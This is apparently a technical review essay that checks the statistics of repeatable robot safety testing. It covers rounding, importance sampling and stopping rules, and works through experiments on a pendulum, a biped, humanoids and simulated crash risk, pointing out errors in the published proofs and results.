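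The limit exists because the test controls absolute error, whereas the half-width rule requires precision relative to the failure rate. A test that only has to be accurate to within τ can treat a safe robot and a much safer one alike, but it cannot tell them apart if both failure rates are well below τ. Plain rounding with a fixed n has the same advantage and weakness, and Capito and colleagues acknowledge that it is also reliable.

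They say that r̄ is easy to obtain in practice and that testers can overestimate it to be safe. However, regulators test robots partly to find the ones that are worse than expected, and the guarantee does not cover those. It does weaken gradually, since the bound on the average error grows with √r*. A robot that fails four times as often as r̄ allows could have up to twice the permitted probability of disagreement.

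### The pendulum

The first tests use a simulated pendulum that balances upright. It is a one-metre rod with a 1 kg mass at the top and a motor at the pivot. Each test starts with a push that gives the pendulum a speed of up to 0.9 m/s in either direction. The motor's torque is limited to 1 N·m, so a hard enough push topples the pendulum whatever the controller does. Under p, the starting velocity follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, cut off at ±0.9 m/s. Two versions of q favour hard pushes.

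Capito and colleagues compared three controllers: a standard PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change; a linear quadratic regulator; and a nonlinear controller that plans ahead with a model. Because only the initial speed varies, they could find each controller's true failure rate almost exactly by trying every speed in steps of 0.002 m/s, which takes about 900 simulations.

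With β = 0.4, τ = 0.1 and r̄ = 0.3, each run took 145,800 tests. For each controller, all 100 runs gave the same estimate, which was within 0.1 of the true rate. Another 100 runs per controller stopped at a relative half-width of 0.001, and no two gave the same estimate.

The comparison makes the rounded test look better than it is. An estimate within 0.1% of the true rate is far more informative than one that may be off by 10 percentage points. The rounded test's cells are 0.14 wide, and rounding the 100 unmatched estimates into them would almost certainly have made those estimates match too.

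The 100 identical results are also weak evidence for the theorem, because a bound that allows 40% disagreement could be badly wrong and still pass this check. If no failure had a weight above 1, the typical error after 145,800 tests would be at most 0.0014, and 100 estimates would spread over about 0.007. A range that narrow has only about a 5% chance of containing a cell boundary. The runs for each controller must also have shared an offset, or their midpoints would have differed, so together they test only one draw of the offset.

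### Rabbit

The second test subject, Rabbit, is a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. Researchers have long used it as a benchmark for walking controllers. In each test it first reaches a steady speed between −1 and 1 m/s. A force then pushes it from the front, switching between two levels in a cycle that repeats 0.1 to 10 times a second. The force's strength setting is between −20 and 80 N. Capito and colleagues compared a controller based on a simplified physical model with one trained by reinforcement learning.

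No standard specifies how often to expect each kind of push on a walking robot, so the tests used a truncated normal distribution for p and a uniform distribution for q. The failure rates therefore apply only to these assumed distributions and cannot predict how often such a robot would fall in use. The true rates are also unknown, because there are too many combinations of speed, force and frequency to test them all.

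With β = 0.4, τ = 0.2 and r̄ = 0.35, each run took 10,939 tests. For each controller, 35 runs gave identical results, and the learned controller appeared riskier. Another 35 runs per controller stopped at a relative half-width of 0.13. When each of these runs was compared with every run of the other controller, the learned controller appeared safer in 35 of the 1,225 pairs.

Capito and colleagues see these reversals as a danger of unrepeatable tests, since a buyer could pick the wrong controller. The danger is real, but the 35 reversals are weak evidence of its size. Each run is in 35 comparisons, so one unusual run could account for all the reversals.

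Rounding also does little to help a buyer choose between similar controllers. Rabbit's cells are 0.29 wide, so two controllers with failure rates of 0.25 and 0.30 would get the same reported number about 83% of the time. Rounding would mostly replace a few wrong rankings with many ties.

A laboratory could meet the accuracy requirement without any testing. Every robot in the class fails between 0% and 35% of the time, so a reported rate of 17.5% would always be within the permitted 20 percentage points of the true rate. Laboratories that all reported 17.5% would also agree with each other.

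### Checking the proof

The argument for repeatability is sound, although the paper does not write it out. Each estimate is on average within βτ/(1 + β) of r*, so two independent estimates are on average no more than 2βτ/(1 + β) apart. As with plain rounding, the probability of disagreement is at most this distance divided by the cell width:

(2βτ/(1 + β)) / (2τ/(1 + β)) = β

This is neater than the proof for plain rounding, because it needs no separate failure chance c.

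However, the bound on the average error contains a mistake. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem multiplies the bracket by the square root of the average of ψ², where ψ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. That average is r*, so the factor is at most √r̄. Capito and colleagues print r̄, which is smaller. To reach the same bound with the correct factor, e^(−t/4) must be multiplied by √r̄. If the term with P is negligible, this multiplies the number of tests by 1/r̄², which is about 11 for the pendulum and 8 for Rabbit, and would be 10,000 for robots that fail at most 1% of the time.

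The claim about accuracy has a different problem. Capito and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to conclude that the error exceeds τ with probability at most 2e^(−2nτ²), which is practically zero in both experiments. In this form the inequality requires every term in the average to lie between 0 and 1, but a failure with an importance weight of 5 contributes 5. The formula also ignores the part of τ that rounding uses up. A valid version is

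2 · exp(−2n(βτ/(1 + β))²/w̄²)

where w̄ is the largest weight. Weng and colleagues include w̄ when they use the inequality in their later paper.

For the pendulum, the omission probably does little harm, because q favours the fast pushes that cause failures and so gives them small weights. Rabbit's q is uniform, so it draws the most common pushes less often than p does. If t rose in small steps, as Capito and colleagues recommend, 10,939 tests imply a divergence of about 2. For a bell-shaped p, the largest weight is then at least about 13. With a weight of 13, the valid bound exceeds 1 and so provides no guarantee.

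With the square root in place, the theorem still guarantees that the reported number is within τ of r* on average. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average. When β = 0.4, it implies that the error exceeds 2τ at most 22% of the time, which is much too weak an assurance for a safety standard.

### The divergence that matters for rare failures

Even with the square root corrected, the formula has a larger problem, because D(p‖q) does not depend on where the robot fails. D(p‖q) is smallest when q equals p, which is plain sampling, so the formula always requires the fewest tests for plain sampling. With the pendulum's settings, even the uncorrected formula gives about 12,200 tests for plain sampling, a twelfth of the number that Capito and colleagues ran. In the cut-in example, making cut-ins more common reduces the tests needed by a factor of 100,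 but the formula would add about 10% to the length of the test.

Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their basic theorem does not suit rare events, for which the error should be small relative to r*. They give another theorem for that case. It replaces p with p_F, the distribution of conditions among the failures that occur under p, and the number of tests needed is then about

e^(D(p_F‖q))

For the car that crashes in 1% of cut-ins and never otherwise, this divergence is 1/r*, or 100,000, under plain sampling and 1,000 when cut-ins are 100 times as common, so it correctly reflects the hundredfold gain.

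Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition under which such estimates converge as failures become rarer. A failure with weight w adds w/n to the estimate. For failures that are typical under p, w/n must become negligible compared with r*, so that the estimate doesn't depend on one or two heavily weighted failures. They also suggest that plain sampling may converge faster than even the best importance sampling when there are enough tests for both methods to work. That could well apply to a pendulum that may fall in up to 30% of tests.

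An organiser cannot calculate D(p_F‖q) in advance, because it depends on which conditions make a particular robot fail. Two robots with the same failure rate can have very different values. Capito and colleagues use a divergence that does not depend on the failures, so they can promise one number of tests for a whole class of robots, but their formula cannot benefit from a good q.

An organiser could get both advantages by guaranteeing that no failure has a weight above some limit w. The variance of one weighted result is then at most r̄w. The average error of an estimate cannot exceed its standard deviation, so about r̄w/(βτ/(1 + β))² tests are enough. If q makes all the dangerous conditions 100 times as common, w is 1/100 and only a hundredth as many tests are needed. The guarantee fails if the robot also falls in conditions that nobody thought were dangerous.

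### How many tests the experiments needed

The table compares the published runs with other ways of choosing n for the same β, τ and r̄. The corrected figures assume that the term with P is negligible.

| | Pendulum | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Cell width | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Tests per published run | 145,800 | 10,939 |
| With √r̄ in place of r̄ | about 1.6 million | about 89,000 |
| With √r̄, plain sampling (q = p) | 135,000 | 11,500 |
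| Plain rounding, c = 0.01, formula in Capito and colleagues | 7,300 | 1,800 |
| Plain rounding, c = 0.01, with the exact cell width | 3,500 | 870 |
| Plain sampling, from its variance | 260 | 70 |

The last row, like the divergence method, guarantees only the average error. It uses an upper bound of √(r̄(1 − r̄)/n) on the standard deviation of a measured failure rate, which holds when r̄ is below one half. For the pendulum, about 260 tests reduce this bound to the required 0.029. The published runs were therefore long enough to guarantee repeatability if the weights of failures were moderate, but the divergence method requires far more tests than necessary to show this.

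Most of the waste comes from the term e^(−t/4). Halving the permitted error means halving this term, which takes 16 times as many tests, whereas an ordinary variance calculation requires four times as many. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they wanted to show where importance sampling starts to work and did not try to find error bounds tight enough for practitioners.

Capito and colleagues report that the divergence method generally needed fewer tests than plain rounding in their comparison, with a smaller advantage when r̄ was large or τ was small. Much of that advantage comes from the missing square root. In the corrected version with β = 0.4 and c = 0.01, the divergence method needs fewer tests than plain rounding only if r̄ is below about 0.7τ. But whenever r̄ is at most 2τ, a laboratory can meet the accuracy requirement without testing by reporting r̄/2, so the method has no useful range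 at these settings.

Capito and colleagues list tighter sample sizes as future work. Their more lasting contributions are probably their definition of a repeatable robot test and their requirement that the organiser be able to say in advance how much effort the test will take.

### Pushing real robots

Engineers have also pushed real robots under controlled conditions, though far fewer times. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) used a compressed-air ram that injury researchers use to strike crash dummies and helmets. The 6.4 kg ram hit Digit, a humanoid robot, from the front as it walked in place. The team tested three controllers with 36 impacts in all. The best controller withstood an impact with a momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s, about that of an Olympic boxer's straight punch.

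The ram was very consistent, with peak speeds between 1.5 and 4.4 m/s staying within 0.1 m/s of a straight-line relation to the air pressure. The robot's state at impact was harder to control, because it swayed and drifted and could be at any point in its step. The researchers argue that forcing every robot into the same phase of its step would be unfair, so this variation has to remain part of the test.

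Harder impacts did not always lead to worse outcomes. This makes q difficult to choose, because a tester who mostly delivers hard pushes may miss the lighter ones that topple the robot, and any such failure that was observed would carry a large weight. Plain sampling avoids this risk. By the variance calculation, about 80 pushes per controller would be enough to reach Rabbit's β and τ, whatever the robot's failure rate. That is several times the average of 12 in the Digit study, but a laboratory could manage it.

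The standards organisation ASTM is drafting a push test for legged robots. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) used the draft procedure on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. A 500-gram steel ball swings from a fixed height into the standing robot, and the tester measures how far the robot shifts and turns. The feet always start in the same positions, 25 cm apart one way and 40 cm the other, but the robot's controller holds the body slightly differently in each trial. The ball therefore strikes a different area each time, which contributes to the scatter in the results.

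## Rounding with a stopping rule based on observed variance

Capito and colleagues fixed the number of tests in advance, using a formula that doesn't account for where a robot fails and so usually requires far more tests than necessary. Weng and colleagues instead let the laboratory measure how much its results vary and stop testing once the estimate is precise enough. Their paper came out as a preprint in 2025 and in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2026. They claim that rounding to shared cells makes any accurate test repeatable with little loss of precision, even if the two laboratories follow somewhat different procedures. The cells in the preprint are too narrow to guarantee this. The stopping rule also contains errors, but a corrected version would be very useful.

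### From an accurate test to a repeatable one

The method applies to any test with a known sampling error γ and failure chance c. Like random rounding, it reports cell midpoints. Weng and colleagues correctly state in their first theorem that the total error is at most γ + α/2, except with probability c.

Their second theorem sets the cell width. If two runs may disagree with probability at most β, the formula is

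α = 2γ · ((1 − c) − √((1 − c)² − (1 − β))) / (1 − c)

and it requires (1 − c)² to be at least 1 − β. With γ = 0.1, c = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the cells are 0.189 wide and the total error is 0.195.

With β = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the formula gives these cells a width of 1.43γ, while the random rounding of Impagliazzo and colleagues needs cells 25γ wide. If the theorem were right, repeatability would require almost nothing beyond accuracy.

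### The initiator and the replicator

Weng and colleagues call the first laboratory the initiator and any later one a replicator.

1. The initiator specifies the test, including the nominal distribution p and the sampling distribution q, and chooses γ, c and β.
2. It sets an upper limit m on the measured quantity and an upper limit w̄ on the importance weights.
3. It calculates α and divides the range of results into cells.
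4. It tests the robot until the stopping rule ends the test, then reports a midpoint.
5. A replicator receives all these settings, including the cell boundaries, and runs the test again with its own samples.

In Impagliazzo and colleagues' definition, both runs use the same procedure. Weng and colleagues relax this by letting two laboratories use different software, random seeds and even versions of q, as long as they follow the same overall specification. For example, one laboratory could sample directly from p while the other adapts q as it samples.

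This relaxation is sound because the argument for rounding requires only that the two estimates be within γ of the same r*. It's also practical, because a laboratory that knows a robot's weaknesses can choose a better q and finish sooner, and it should still report the same number.

The two laboratories must estimate the same r*, but they may not if the robot's performance drifts. Weng and colleagues claim too much when they conclude that their method suits such robots. They prove that the estimate converges to r* by showing that the squared error tends to shrink as tests accumulate, and they note that the results need not all come from one distribution. But the proof assumes that every weighted result has an expected value of r*, whatever the earlier results were. If a robot's failure rate climbs from 1% to 2% as its motors heat up, a laboratory that runs 500 tests and one that runs 5,000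 are estimating different average failure rates.

### The empirical Bernstein bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose limit when failures are rare because it ignores the variance of the results. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance and gives a much tighter limit when the variance is small. Testers rarely know the variance in advance, so an empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance of the results so far and adds an allowance in case that figure is too low. Weng and colleagues take their bound from *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer, 2009), which improved the constants in such bounds.

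Let V be the observed variance of n weighted results, and let R be the largest value that one result can take, which is m times w̄. The bound on the error, in the form that Weng and colleagues intended, is

√(2V · ln(2/c) / n) + 7R · ln(2/c) / (3(n − 1))

The laboratory stops when this sum is no larger than γ. The first term halves when the number of tests quadruples, and the second, the range term, halves when the number of tests doubles. The range term accounts for rare, large results that have not occurred yet. After 100 tests without a failure, V is zero, so only the range term keeps the laboratory from concluding that the robot never fails.

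The table shows how many tests plain sampling needs to estimate a failure rate to within half a percentage point, with c = 0.01.

| True failure rate | Hoeffding's inequality | Empirical Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 106,000 | 111,000 |
| 10% | 106,000 | 43,000 |
| 1% | 106,000 | 8,400 |
| 0.1% | 106,000 | 3,700 |

The empirical bound is slightly worse when the variance is as large as possible and far better when failures are rare. A good q helps further, because it lowers both the variance and the largest weight.

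Weng and colleagues suggest using both bounds and stopping as soon as either allows it. This lets the laboratory calculate the maximum length of the test before it starts, since Hoeffding's inequality sets that maximum at R² · ln(2/c)/(2γ²). To keep the stated confidence, the laboratory would have to divide c between the two bounds.

### Why the cells are too narrow

Two estimates that are each within γ of r* can be up to 2γ apart. The formula never gives cells wider than 2γ, so the two estimates may be too far apart to share a cell, wherever the boundaries are. Agreement then depends on how often the estimates are far apart, which accuracy alone does not limit.

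The proof fills the gap with an assumption. If estimates are spread evenly between r* − γ and r* + γ, two of them are within a distance d of each other with probability

(4γd − d²) / (4γ²)

Weng and colleagues take this as the minimum for any accurate test, but an accurate test can fall below it. For example, a test that returns r* − γ half the time and r* + γ the other half is always accurate to within γ, but half of its pairs of results are 2γ apart. The formula would put more than 99% of pairs within 1.9γ. If the cells are narrower than 2γ, two runs of this test agree only half the time. Averages of many samples do not behave like this, but the theorem is supposed to cover every accurate test.

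The next step contains a calculation error. With randomly placed cells, two estimates a distance d apart share a cell with probability (α − d)/α, as long as d is less than α. Averaging this over the assumed distances gives

∫ ((α − d)/α) · ((4γ − 2d)/(4γ²)) dd = (6γα − α²) / (12γ²)

where d runs from 0 to α. The preprint has (4γα − α²)/(4γ²) instead. That is the probability that two estimates are less than α apart, so the published result treats all such pairs as if they shared a cell. For cells 2γ wide it gives certain agreement, while the integral gives 2/3. For cells 4γ wide it gives no agreement at all, although widening randomly placed cells can only make agreement more likely.

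The table shows how often two laboratories would actually agree when γ = 0.1, c = 0.05 and β = 0.1. The theorem's guarantee for these settings is 90%. The first two rows assume that the 5% of estimates outside the permitted range never match anything.

| How the estimates scatter | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Half at r* − γ, half at r* + γ | 45% |
| Evenly between r* − γ and r* + γ | 58.5% |
| Normally, with 95% of estimates within γ of r* | 70% |

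The third row is the most realistic for a test that stops as soon as it is accurate enough, and its disagreement rate is still three times the permitted rate.

Weng and colleagues also drop the random offset. They let the organiser place the boundaries in any way, including by hand, as long as they stay fixed for all laboratories. But the probability (α − d)/α in their proof holds only for randomly placed cells, and dropping random placement brings back the problem of a robot whose r* lies on a boundary.

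The theorem implies too few tests for small β, so one could tell that something was wrong even without checking the proof. Because α never exceeds 2γ, a tester who wants a total error of τ can set γ = τ/2. With c = β/2, Hoeffding's inequality then gives 2 · ln(4/β)/τ² tests, so cutting the disagreement probability from 10% to 0.1% would take only 2.25 times as many. But Impagliazzo and colleagues proved a lower bound that grows in proportion to 1/β² in the worst case, which means the same reduction would take 10,000 times as many.

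### Errors in the stopping rule

In the preprint, the range term contains R² instead of R. This cannot be right, because the minimum number of samples would then depend on the unit of measurement. Converting millimetres to metres divides γ and the variance term by 1,000 but R² by a million. In Weng and colleagues' positioning test on a humanoid robot, R = 6 mm, γ = 0.1 mm and c = 0.05. With R², the test needs at least 3,100 samples if the measurements are in millimetres and 5 if they are in metres. With R, the minimum is 518 in either unit.

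Squaring makes the test too long when R is above 1 and too short when R is below 1, which is the dangerous case. In the crash-risk experiment, R is 0.0001, γ is 3 × 10⁻⁹ and c is 0.01. The squared range term would allow the test to stop after 43 simulated drives, while the correct term requires at least 412,000.

The limit R can also be set too low. Weng and colleagues say that testers with structural insight or empirical evidence may use a smaller limit than m times w̄. This is safe only if no result can exceed the smaller limit. In the earlier example of a car that crashes on debris, nearly every laboratory would see only cut-in crashes, which have a weight of 1/100, and might set R too low for a debris crash, which has a weight of 100.

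Two further corrections are needed. The bound with ln(2/c) limits the error in only one direction. A two-sided guarantee needs ln(4/c), which makes the range term about 19% larger at c = 0.05. Weng and colleagues' proof also uses a version of the inequality that requires independent results, but results in adaptive importance sampling are not independent because each q depends on earlier ones.

### Checking after every test

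The empirical Bernstein bound holds with probability 1 − c when the number of tests is chosen in advance. Weng and colleagues instead recalculate it after every test and stop the first time it falls to γ. Each check is another chance for the bound to be wrong, and the proof does not account for this.

Statisticians know this problem from clinical trials. If researchers calculate an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each of five equal batches of patients, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 14%. With ten batches it is about 19%, and if the trial never ended, some interval would eventually miss.

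In a robot test, the error tends to make the robot look more reliable than it is. If few failures happen to occur early on, the estimated failure rate and the observed variance are both low, so the test is more likely to stop then. The effect is probably small in many tests, because the range term rules out very early stopping and the bound is loose. The humanoid's runs, for example, all stopped within a few samples of one another. But a laboratory that wants to guarantee an error probability of c needs a bound that allows for repeated checks.

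Such a bound is called time-uniform because, with probability 1 − c, it holds at all times at once, so the laboratory can stop whenever it likes. One way to build it is to divide c among the checks, giving c/2 to the first, c/6 to the second and c/(k(k + 1)) to the kth. These shares add up to no more than c, however many checks there are.

The number of extra tests this rule requires depends on how often the laboratory checks whether it can stop. Suppose it stops at 600 tests and c is 0.05. In the original bound, ln(2/c) is 3.7. If the laboratory has checked after every test, this term rises to 16.5. The required number of tests is roughly proportional to this term, so the test becomes about 4.5 times as long. If the laboratory checks only after 75, 150, 300 and 600 tests, the term is 6.7, but it may then run up to twice as many tests as it needs.

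A betting argument gives tighter time-uniform bounds. A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each test result, at odds that would be fair if the true value were r. If r is correct, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 1/c dollars is at most c. The tester can therefore check after every test and rule out any r against which the gambler has reached 1/c dollars. With well-chosen bets, this constant checking widens the bounds by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the number of tests. The argument only requires the gambler to place each bet before seeing the result, so it also works for adaptive importance sampling. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) uses methods of this kind to compare robot control policies.

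### The corrected width and its cost

With the random offset restored, the width that accuracy alone can justify is the one from random rounding:

α = 2γ / (β − 2c)

Weng and colleagues set c = 0.05 and β = 0.1 in both of their humanoid experiments, which makes the denominator zero. If the two runs are independent, a slightly sharper calculation gives a finite width of 722γ. In the positioning test, each cell would then be 72 mm wide, although the displacements are at most 6 mm.

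With c = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the corrected total error is 13.5γ, compared with 1.71γ in the preprint. To match the preprint's total error, a laboratory has to make γ about 7.9 times smaller. This takes about 8 times as many tests if the range term dominates the bound, and about 62 times as many if the variance term does.

A stopping rule based on observed variance still needs far fewer tests than Hoeffding's inequality. For the robot that fails once in 1,000 tests, Hoeffding's inequality required 12 billion tests at β = 0.1. The empirical Bernstein bound, with the corrections for range and direction, falls to the required γ after about 56 million. Checking each time the number of tests doubles would raise this to roughly 100 million, about three times as many as a tester who already knows the failure rate would need.

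The corrected width extends to more than two laboratories. If k laboratories test the same robot, all their estimates lie within γ of r*, except with probability at most kc. The estimates then fit in an interval 2γ wide, so the cells have to be 2γ/(β − kc) wide. With c = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is 40γ for five laboratories, compared with 25γ for two. Weng and colleagues propose replacing (1 − c)² with (1 − c)^k in their formula, but this leaves the formula's errors in place.

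In practice, laboratories may agree often even with the preprint's narrow cells, because agreement depends on how far apart their estimates actually are. For normally distributed errors and a random offset, the 90% agreement promised at c = 0.05 and β = 0.1 holds if the typical error is no more than about a sixth of γ. A cautious limit R can make the error this small, because the range term keeps the test running long after the estimate has settled. However, reducing the typical error to γ/6 takes about nine times as many tests as keeping 95% of estimates within γ. The organiser also cannot promise this level of agreement in advance without knowing how cautious R is for the robot being tested.

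If the aim is only to confirm a published result, the initiator and replicator could use a method that needs fewer trials. The initiator finishes its test first and centres a cell 4γ wide on its estimate. When both estimates are within γ of r*, they are at most 2γ apart, so the replicator's estimate falls in the same cell. The two laboratories report the same number except with probability 2c, and that number is within γ of r* except with probability c. The lower bound does not rule this out, because the replicator's report depends on the initiator's data. For the same reason, the replicator's agreement is weaker evidence than an independent result. If the initiator understated the failure rate by γ, the replicator would almost always confirm its number.

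## Three robot tests run with the rounded method

Weng and colleagues tried their method on three tests: hand positioning on a humanoid, crash risk in simulated traffic, and velocity tracking on the same model of humanoid. Nearly all the repeat runs gave the same number, although the cells were too narrow to guarantee it. The runs were long enough to explain this agreement in the positioning test but seem far too short to explain it in the crash-risk test, where the reported reduction in the number of tests also remains unexplained.

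| | Hand positioning | Crash risk | Velocity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Average displacement | Crashes per 400-metre drive | Error score from 0 to 1 |
| Sampling error γ | 0.1 mm | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.04 |
| Failure chance c | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Allowed disagreement β | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Assumed largest result R | 6 mm | 0.0001 | 0.7 |
| Cell width α | 0.189 mm | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.076 |
| Total error | 0.195 mm | 5.14 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.078 |
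| Matching results | 196 of 200 repeats | 95 of 100 pairs | All 40 simulated runs; both real runs |
| Tests per run | 598 to 601 | At most about 150 | Up to 650 simulated; 222 and 240 real |

### Two hundred repeats on the G1

In the positioning test, which Weng and colleagues adapted from ISO 9283, the G1 humanoid repeatedly returns its hand to one reference point. They ran the test once as the initiator and then 200 times as the replicator. In 196 of the repeats, the average displacement fell in the same cell as in the first run.

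The runs took 598 to 601 readings, which shows that the program used the correct range term. The squared term printed in the preprint would have required at least 3,100.

After 600 readings, the range term accounts for 0.086 mm of the permitted 0.1 mm, leaving 0.014 mm for the variance term. This implies that single readings had a standard deviation of about 0.12 mm. If the readings were independent, about six would have been enough to keep 95% of averages within 0.1 mm of the true value. The runs were 100 times longer because Weng and colleagues cautiously assumed that a displacement could be as large as 6 mm, well above anything they observed. Assuming 3 mm would have cut each run to about 320 readings.

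This caution explains the agreement. An average of 600 such readings has a typical error of 0.005 mm, so the cells were 37 times as wide as that error. With randomly placed boundaries, two runs would disagree about 3% of the time, close to the 2% that Weng and colleagues observed. One would therefore expect this result from very long runs, and it provides little evidence about whether their formula for the cell width is right.

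The four exceptions could be sampling error if the G1's true average was about 0.01 mm from a boundary. If it was further away, something about the robot or the set-up must have changed in those runs.

The lengths of the 200 runs had a range of only 3 readings. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, chance differences in the observed variance would typically have produced a range of about 14. The scatter may have been far from normal, or the runs may not have been fully independent, in which case the 196 matches would be weaker evidence than they appear.

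For comparison, Weng and colleagues also made 200 runs of 700 readings each and reported the averages without rounding. Both the averages and the standard deviations within runs varied, and the team concluded that the ISO procedure fails to give repeatable results on this robot. But the rounded method's improvement came from how the testers reported the results. An average of 700 readings is slightly more precise than one of 600, so rounding these 200 averages to the same cells should have produced about as many matches, unless the true average was very close to a cell boundary.

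Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not make this test inherently more efficient. The displacement hardly depended on where the hand started, so no choice of q could have reduced the scatter much. The saving of 100 readings per run means little, because Weng and colleagues chose the figure of 700 themselves and ISO 9283 specifies 30.

### Rounded estimates of crash risk

To estimate crash risk, Weng and colleagues added rounding and the new stopping rule to NADE, a traffic simulation that makes other cars behave dangerously and weights the crashes to correct for it. They ran 100 pairs of tests on one simulated driving system, and the two tests gave the same crash rate in 95 pairs.

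They also report that their longest run took about 600 times fewer tests than the longest run of the original NADE and about 80 times fewer than its average run. The longest original run took nearly 90,000 tests, so the longest rounded run took about 150. This fits another of their comparisons, in which the rounded method needed about a million times fewer tests than normal traffic, where the original researchers needed 141 million drives.

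Rounding cannot cause this saving, because it happens after the tests are over. The sampler was the same in both versions, so each drive should have provided the same amount of information. The only thing that could shorten the test is a looser stopping rule, but the new rule was stricter. The original runs stopped at a relative half-width of 0.03, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹ in absolute terms, with 95% confidence. The rounded runs had to bring the sampling error down to 3 × 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. By the usual normal approximation, this should take

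(5/3)² × (2.576/1.96)² ≈ 4.8

times as many tests. The average original run took about 12,000, so the rounded runs should have needed about 58,000. They stopped after fewer than 1 in 380 of that number.

Weng and colleagues describe the two versions as similarly accurate because they compare the original tolerance of 5 × 10⁻⁹ with the rounded version's total error of 5.14 × 10⁻⁹. That total includes the rounding error, but the stopping rule depends only on γ, which is smaller than the total.

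The original runs may have used a threshold of 0.3, which would fit their length better. That would make the discrepancy larger, because the rounded version would need more than 400 times as many tests as the original.

### Possible explanations for the saving

The stopping rule should have prevented such short runs, since the correct range term requires at least 412,000 drives when R = 0.0001. Weng and colleagues say this value of R was very conservative and that the largest weighted result they observed was about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. Even with that result as R, the minimum would be about 1,400 drives, more than nine times as many as in their longest run.

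If the program used the squared range term here, that could explain why the range term did not prolong the runs, since the squared term requires only 43 drives. The positioning test evidently used the correct term, however. The variance term also has to be small enough, and for a run of 150 drives the standard deviation of the weighted results would have to be only about 5% of their average. That would require almost every drive to end in a crash and all the crashes to have nearly the same weight.

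The agreement between runs is just as hard to explain. Each cell's width was less than 3% of the crash rate. For 95% of pairs to match, the typical error of each estimate had to be below 1% of the crash rate, even with the best placement of the boundaries. If the system crashed in 4.6% of drives, as in 2021, a run of 150 drives would contain about seven crashes, and the typical error of its estimate would be at least 37% of the crash rate.

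The largest weighted result, 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, is only about twice the crash rate, so if each result came from a single drive, nearly half of all drives must have ended in a crash. In 2021 the average crash counted for about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the reported maximum. Averages over many drives would fit the reported results much better, since they vary little and rarely exceed twice the overall average. The program may have treated a batch of drives, or a running average, as one test. If it used batches, the true number of drives would be much larger than 150, and some or all of the saving would disappear.

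This explanation is a guess, and confirming it would require the code. The 80-fold saving is not a sound basis for planning a test until someone reproduces the runs and counts the drives.

Weng and colleagues compared their estimates with the crash rate from normal traffic and found all of them within the total error of 5.14 × 10⁻⁹. However, the 2021 researchers had stopped the normal-traffic test once its result was precise to within 30% at 90% confidence, which is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ in either direction. That uncertainty is about nine times as large as the error bound being checked, so the comparison could reveal a large bias but cannot confirm an accuracy of 3%.

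They also report that their rule requires over a million times fewer tests than Hoeffding's inequality. Most of this difference comes from the cautious limit R rather than from the two inequalities, because the number of tests Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with R². With R = 0.0001, it requires 2.9 billion drives. With the largest observed result as the limit, it would require about 34,000, though a laboratory could not safely set R that way.

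The number of drives matters because Weng and colleagues suggest that their method could make it practical to estimate crash risk through physical testing. They compare the test's length with Euro NCAP's 134 car-to-car scenarios, each of which covers a similar distance. If the test takes 58,000 drives at five minutes each, completing it on a single track would take about 200 days of continuous driving.

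In 2023, the NADE group got a rough estimate from 156 runs of a real car on a highway track, but reaching the precision that Weng and colleagues claim would take more than 600 times as many runs.

### Following velocity commands

The third experiment measured how well a G1 walks at the speed an operator requests. Weng and colleagues chose this task because they knew of no standard or widely recognised benchmark for it. They used a walking controller published by Unitree and trained in simulation with reinforcement learning. The controller receives the requested forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, but no measurement of the robot's actual speed, so it cannot correct its speed directly.

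1. The robot steps in place for at least three seconds.
2. The tester draws a random command, with speeds of up to 0.3 m/s in either direction and a turning rate of up to 0.3 radians per second, and holds it constant.
3. The robot walks for at least five seconds while the tester records its motion 50 times a second.
4. The tester compares the last three seconds, or 150 readings, with the command.

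The score for one test is

ψ = 1 − exp(−6 Σ‖s_i − s_d‖²)

where s_i is the measured motion at reading i, s_d is the command, and the sum runs over all 150 readings. A score of 0 means perfect tracking, and large errors bring the score close to 1.

As printed, the formula penalises even small errors very heavily because it adds up the squared errors instead of averaging them. A constant error of 0.1 m/s would score 0.9999. A robot that followed every command perfectly on average, but swayed one centimetre to each side once a second, would score about 0.83. Weng and colleagues reported averages of 0.47 and 0.39, so their program probably took the mean over the readings. In that case, a robot that stood perfectly still throughout would score about 0.40 on average, assuming the commands are uniformly distributed. A G1 that scores 0.39 while walking may still be following its commands, since much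 of its score could come from sway, but the score alone is not enough to establish this.

### Forty simulated runs with different samplers

Weng and colleagues used this test to check their claim that two laboratories can use different sampling methods and still report the same number. They ran each of four methods ten times in simulation. One was plain sampling. Another was importance sampling from a fixed q, fitted to 300 earlier simulated tests. This q favoured commands near the limits of the range because the robot tracked those less well.

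The other two used adaptive importance sampling. They drew 10% of commands from p and the rest from a distribution q that the program updated after every 10 or 30 tests. Each update moved q only a tenth of the way towards a distribution fitted to the latest batch, so one unusual batch could not change q much.

All 40 runs gave 0.47, although plain sampling took up to 650 tests and the adaptive method with batches of 30 took as few as 442. This agreement is the best experimental support for letting laboratories choose their own q. It was not guaranteed, because the run lengths imply a typical error of about 0.01 per estimate. With that error and cells 0.076 wide, all 40 runs would agree for only about 40% of randomly placed boundaries.

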